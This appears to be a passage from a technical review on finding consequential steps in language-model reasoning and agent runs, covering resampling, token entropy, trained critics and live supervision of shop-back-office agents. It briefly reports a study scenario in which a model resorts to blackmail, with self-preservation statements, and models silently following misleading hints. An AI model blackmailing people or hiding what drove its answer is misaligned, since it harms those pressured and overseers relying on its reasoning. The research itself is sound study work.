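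Researchers instead replace a step with something the agent could plausibly have written, usually a fresh sample from the same model, and compare how often the task then succeeds. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether the replacement has to come from the model itself. They inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into a model's reasoning in a scenario where it may resort to blackmail. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other models had little effect on the rate of blackmail. Similar sentences that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. Inserting text from outside the model can therefore make an important step look unimportant.

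### The same measure for tokens, sentences and tool calls

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, define the importance of a reasoning step as its advantage, the quantity that dueling networks estimate for game actions:

advantage of a step = chance of success after the step − chance of success with a fresh sample in its place

Success can mean a correct answer or, when the aim is to explain what the model did, the same answer as in the original run. Du and colleagues mostly use the second. In one solution to a geometry problem, the model twice checked for a mistake, in nearly the same words. The first check did not change the chance of reaching its final answer, but during the second the model found a sign error, which raised the chance from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

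The same comparison works for units of different sizes:

| Unit | Replacement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Another token the model considers likely | Final answer after the model continues |
| Sentence | Another sentence the model writes from the same point | Final answer after the model continues |
| Tool call | A fresh call by the agent, or a chosen alternative | Whether the completed task passes a check |

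*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies it to whole agent steps, resampling one step under the same policy and measuring how the outcomes shift.

Advantage describes the step the agent took, so it doesn't measure true criticality, which is a property of the moment. The average advantage over all the steps an agent might sample at a given moment is always zero, just as the expected loss is zero when random actions are drawn with the policy's own probabilities. To measure the criticality of the moment, a researcher has to measure how widely the outcomes of the sampled steps vary.

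A step can also be necessary but have zero advantage. Suppose a model evaluating a logical expression always works out one part correctly. Without that part it would get the wrong answer, but the advantage is zero because a fresh sample would contain it too. Du and colleagues accept this because the step adds nothing to what the model was already going to do. Someone worried about a fault or an attacker altering the step would need a different measure.

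### Resampling as the reference

The best-known procedure comes from Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*. They studied a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, one sentence at a time:

1. Keep the text up to the sentence, and let the model write the rest 100 times without it.
2. Keep the text including the sentence, and let the model write the rest 100 times.
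3. From the first set, discard the runs in which the replacement sentence means much the same as the original.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

The comparison uses the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

importance = KL(answers with a different sentence, answers with the original sentence)

This number does not show whether the sentence helped or hurt. Du and colleagues point out that it can also rise when only the chances of the wrong answers change. For example, if the correct answer stays at 50% while two wrong answers swap chances of 40% and 10%, the KL divergence is 0.42.

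Bogdan and colleagues studied one correct and one incorrect solution to each of 10 mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter model solved 25% to 75% of the time. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. When importance was measured by resampling, sentences that planned or expressed doubt about earlier work were more important on average than sentences that did calculations. An older method, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer, had ranked calculations as most important. In a problem about converting a number to binary, resampling identified sentence 13 as important because the model abandoned a shortcut there that led to the wrong answer. The older method missed this sentence because the model could not yet state the right answer at that point.

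Bogdan and colleagues also tested two measures based on attention, the part of the network that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. The first is how much attention a sentence receives from attention heads (small units within a layer) that concentrate on a few sentences. Its rank correlation with the sentence's effect on later sentences, as measured by resampling, was only 0.22. The second measure blocks all attention to one sentence and records how the predictions for each later sentence change. Its rank correlation with resampling was 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The researchers consider this substantial given the noise in resampling and the differences between the measures, but the correlations are too weak for either measure to replace resampling. Both measures also need the later sentences, so they cannot flag a step as it happens.

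**The cost.** Resampling a solution of 100 sentences 100 times each, with an average of 2,500 tokens left to write, takes:

100 × 100 × 2,500 = 25 million tokens

This is about 5,000 times as much text as the solution itself. At 50 tokens per second, a single process would need almost six days to generate it, though many processes can run in parallel. Using the average lengths from Bogdan and colleagues, the total is about 30 million tokens.

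Even this leaves considerable noise. If the chance of success is near 50%, the difference between two sets of 100 runs has a standard error of 7 percentage points. Du and colleagues used 50 runs per step, which raises it to 10 points, and some of their solutions had hundreds of steps. They reduced the noise by assuming that the chance of success stays constant between jumps, and then looking for the jumps. They call a step consequential if there is at least a 95% probability that it changed the chance of success by more than 10 points.

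Removing a sentence may have no effect because the model makes the same point later. Macar and colleagues therefore also used a stricter measure, which compares runs in which the idea never returned. In the blackmail scenario, all kinds of sentences had fairly similar importance under the simpler measure. Under the stricter one, sentences that planned the blackmail stood out, while statements about self-preservation had almost no effect.

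A hint can change a model's answer without any single reasoning step being decisive. Macar and colleagues also gave a model misleading hints about multiple-choice questions. They then removed the hint and had the model continue from various points in solutions that had followed it without mentioning it. The chance of the hinted answer usually rose gradually over the solution. If ten sentences each added 4 percentage points, they would change the result by 40 points, but none would pass a 10-point threshold. A hint can also determine the answer before the reasoning starts. When Du and colleagues added a hint to questions about who was in the wrong in a dispute, the share of responses with a consequential step fell from 58% to 15%.

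### Token entropy as the cheap proxy

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, so the entropy formula used for game agents also works here, with the vocabulary in place of the list of actions. The calculation requires no extra runs, but it does require access to the probabilities. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested only models with public weights because the providers of closed models do not supply these probabilities.

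*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition problems. Just over half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and 20% exceeded 0.672. Many of the tokens with the highest average entropy were words that connect or redirect an argument, such as "however", "wait" and "suppose", while word endings and fragments of code or formulas had the lowest averages. The paper calls the high-entropy tokens "forks" because the model could continue in several directions.

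They tested this idea in two ways. First, they changed the sampling temperature separately for the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy (the forks) and for the rest. Lowering the temperature at the forks hurt the model's scores more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it did much less harm at the forks than elsewhere, where it could produce nonsense.

Second, they trained models by reinforcement learning but updated them only on the top 20% of tokens. Average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks was higher than with training on all tokens:

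| Model size (parameters) | All tokens | Top 20% by entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 66.6% | 70.7% |
| 14 billion | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| 8 billion | 53.7% | 54.2% |

The gain for the smallest model was negligible, and training it only on the other 80% of tokens made it much worse. These results show where training is useful, not whether a particular high-entropy token changed an answer. A later experiment in *What Broke & Why* (2026) has the same limit. It found a rank correlation of 0.95 between a token's entropy and how much training changed the model's predictions at that token, based on 2,048 tokens from mathematics problems.

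Several papers argue that most high-entropy tokens are not important decisions. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model choosing between "company" and "company's", where entropy is high but the meaning is nearly the same. Its method uses entropy only to find candidate tokens, then substitutes other tokens and lets the model continue. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most planning tokens have high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens are planning tokens. If planning tokens are the ones that matter, entropy would produce few false negatives but very many false positives.

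*What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) separates entropy about content from the rest, and derives how often the two would rank a pair of tokens differently. If total entropy and content entropy follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the share of reversed pairs is:

1/2 − arcsin(r) / π

With a correlation of 0.5, they disagree about one pair in three. With 0.9, they still disagree about one in seven.

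There is less evidence for whole agent steps. *Native Active Perception as Reasoning for Omni-Modal Understanding* (2026) compared entropy with the step that another language model picked as the main fork, which is a judgement rather than a measured effect. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) has a more suitable design. It records several uncertainty scores at every step and measures what intervening there would achieve, even at steps that no score would have flagged, so it can reveal false negatives.

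### Why high entropy matters here and low entropy in games

Low entropy indicates a critical state in game agents trained to act randomly where they can, whereas researchers studying language models look for high entropy. The game research estimates true criticality, which is how much worse the agent does when it departs from its policy, while the language-model research uses resampling to measure how much the outcome depends on the agent's own random sampling.

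The table below shows both for an invented agent with two options. Unless noted otherwise, one option leads to success 90% of the time and the other 10%. The last column is the standard deviation of the chance of success over the agent's choices.

| Moment | Entropy in nats | Loss from choosing at random | Spread from the agent's own sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% sure of the right option | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
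| Undecided between right and wrong | 0.69 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Undecided between two options that both succeed 90% of the time | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% sure of the wrong option | 0.06 | −0.39 | 0.08 |

In the first row, a random choice would do serious damage, but the agent will hardly ever make a wrong choice by itself. In the second, a random choice would do no extra damage because the agent is already choosing at random, and the result depends on luck. High entropy flags the second row but also the third, which is the case of "company" and "company's". Neither measure detects the fourth, where the agent is confidently wrong.

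Low entropy is a poor sign of criticality in text, since it would flag more than half of all tokens. Wang and colleagues attribute the low entropy to prior training and the need for fluent language, which leave only one sensible continuation at most points. Some of these tokens still matter a great deal. An agent that copies a refund of €134.10 into a payment form may be almost certain of every digit, so resampling would show no effect, even though a wrong first digit could be expensive.

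Bogdan and colleagues discard samples that have the same meaning as the original. This leaves only runs in which the model did something different, so resampling comes closer to measuring how much a deviation worsens the outcome. But the method works worst where the model is most certain. If 97 of 100 samples repeat the original point, only three are left for the comparison.

### Can another model pick out the important steps?

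Du and colleagues compared another low-compute measure with resampling. They asked language models to read a solution and rate each step, and also trained models, called critics, to predict the measured effects. For the smallest solver without its extended reasoning mode, only about 2% of steps were consequential.

The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.02 here for a random one. Because resampling is noisy, the highest achievable score was estimated by comparing one half of the runs with the other.

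| Solutions that ended in | Trained critics | Achievable score |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer | 0.28–0.30 | About 0.6 |
| A correct answer | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 |

Models without this training did worse, and the best of them scored about a ninth of what was achievable. The critics may look better on wrong answers than they are, because those solutions often end with a consequential step that is easy to spot, where the model gives its wrong answer.

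The critics were more reliable for the few steps they rated highest. In solutions that ended in a wrong answer, 55% to 60% of the critics' top 0.5% of steps were consequential, about as many as the noise allows. But if 2% of all steps are consequential, that top 0.5% would include only about one in seven of them. This comparison is close to the one missing for game agents, but it tests only judgements of the text, not token entropy.

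### Replaying an agent's failures

For agents that use tools, Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, test whether changing one action would have prevented a failure. Their agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they read documents, issue refunds, cancel orders, send emails and adjust stock. The simulator is deterministic, and a program can restore it exactly to any earlier step. Another model names a step and a replacement action. The original agent then carries on alone, five times:

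causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the agent's original action at the same step

The second term, the placebo, subtracts the successes the agent would have achieved just by trying again from that point. Causal repair is the difference between the Q-values of two actions, so it measures how much a better action helps rather than how much a random one hurts.

Canale and Soulis collected 62 failures that agents repeated on fresh attempts and rarely recovered from when restarted. The failed runs averaged 66 steps. Thirteen models each saw the complete runs, were told that the runs had failed, and proposed one correction per run. xAI's Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair, at 51 percentage points, and the lowest was 32. No difference between models was significant after adjusting for multiple comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

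Small differences in which step is changed can matter. In one 44-step run, nine models replaced the agent's email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one of five with its original email. A tenth model changed the refund at step 42, and the agent then succeeded in none of five attempts, compared with three of five with its original refund.

Agreement between models about the decisive step is also a poor substitute for replay. Canale and Soulis ranked the models by how often each chose the step that the others chose most, and this ranking correlated only 0.43 with the ranking by causal repair. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra agreed with the others most often, on 87% of the failures, but came eighth in causal repair.

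In a second test, five models supervised runs as they unfolded, without knowing how they would end. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor could let it proceed or replace it, but could replace only one action per run. The test used the 62 failures and 25 runs that would have succeeded without intervention.

| Supervisor | Failing runs with an intervention | Gain in success rate on failing runs (points) | Successful runs with an intervention |
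|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 | 3 of 25 |

The supervisors intervened in nearly every failing run, but fewer than half of these runs succeeded as a result. Recognizing a failing run was much easier than working out when and how to intervene. It was also easier than it would usually be, because Canale and Soulis left out runs that could have gone either way. Failures would also make up a smaller share of runs in ordinary use. If 5% of runs were failing and a supervisor intervened in all of these and in 12% of the others, about 70% of its interventions would be false alarms. In this test, false alarms did almost no harm beyond the interruption.

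GPT-6.1 Sol gained 45.2 points when it was given the complete runs of the same failures, 14.5 points more than when it supervised the agent live. It tended to intervene early and make the agent read a document, but the agent could still repeat its mistake afterward. The other three models that took both tests showed no significant difference between them. These results come from one simulated workplace, and a single agent produced 41 of the 62 failures.

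Like the reward-drop tests, ReplayRCA examines only selected steps, so it can miss important ones. Replaying a 66-step run five times from every step would take about 11,000 agent steps for the original actions alone, since 33 steps remain on average.

### When the action cannot be replayed

The simulator can undo a refund, but replaying a real bank transfer five times would send the money five more times. The effect of a wrong email can't be undone either once the customer has read it. A test copy of the company's systems would avoid these effects, but it would not contain the customer's reply, and other people may have changed the records since the original run. For live tools with lasting effects, the comparison can only be made in a simulation.

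A label for irreversible actions is a proxy that is much easier to compute. Canale and Soulis label five tools as irreversible: those that issue a refund, cancel an order, send an email, adjust stock and declare the task complete. The label needs no token probabilities and does not depend on the agent's confidence. It marks the last chance to prevent lasting damage, so it can replace a criticality score for deciding where an agent should pause. When GPT-6.1 Sol could choose any step of a finished run, 90% of its valid corrections came at one of these actions, although these actions make up only about a quarter of the steps.

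The label cannot replace an estimate of how much is at stake or how likely the agent is to be wrong. In the 44-step run described above, the agent's refunds of €134.10 and €2.66 carry the same label. Runs averaged 17 labelled actions, and in Turan's model a human reviewer has an assumed capacity of 25 reviews, so the reviewer would start to tire during the second run. To choose among the labelled actions, a program would still need the rule for asking described earlier.

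The label also misses mistakes that begin with a harmless action. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that doesn't read the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Only step 40 has a label, so a supervisor checking that step has to notice that the agent never read the policy. In 17 of the 33 failures on tasks that included images, the agent never opened an image. A fixed list of tools is harder to write for an agent that can run any command on a computer, since the same delete command may remove a temporary file or the only copy of a database.
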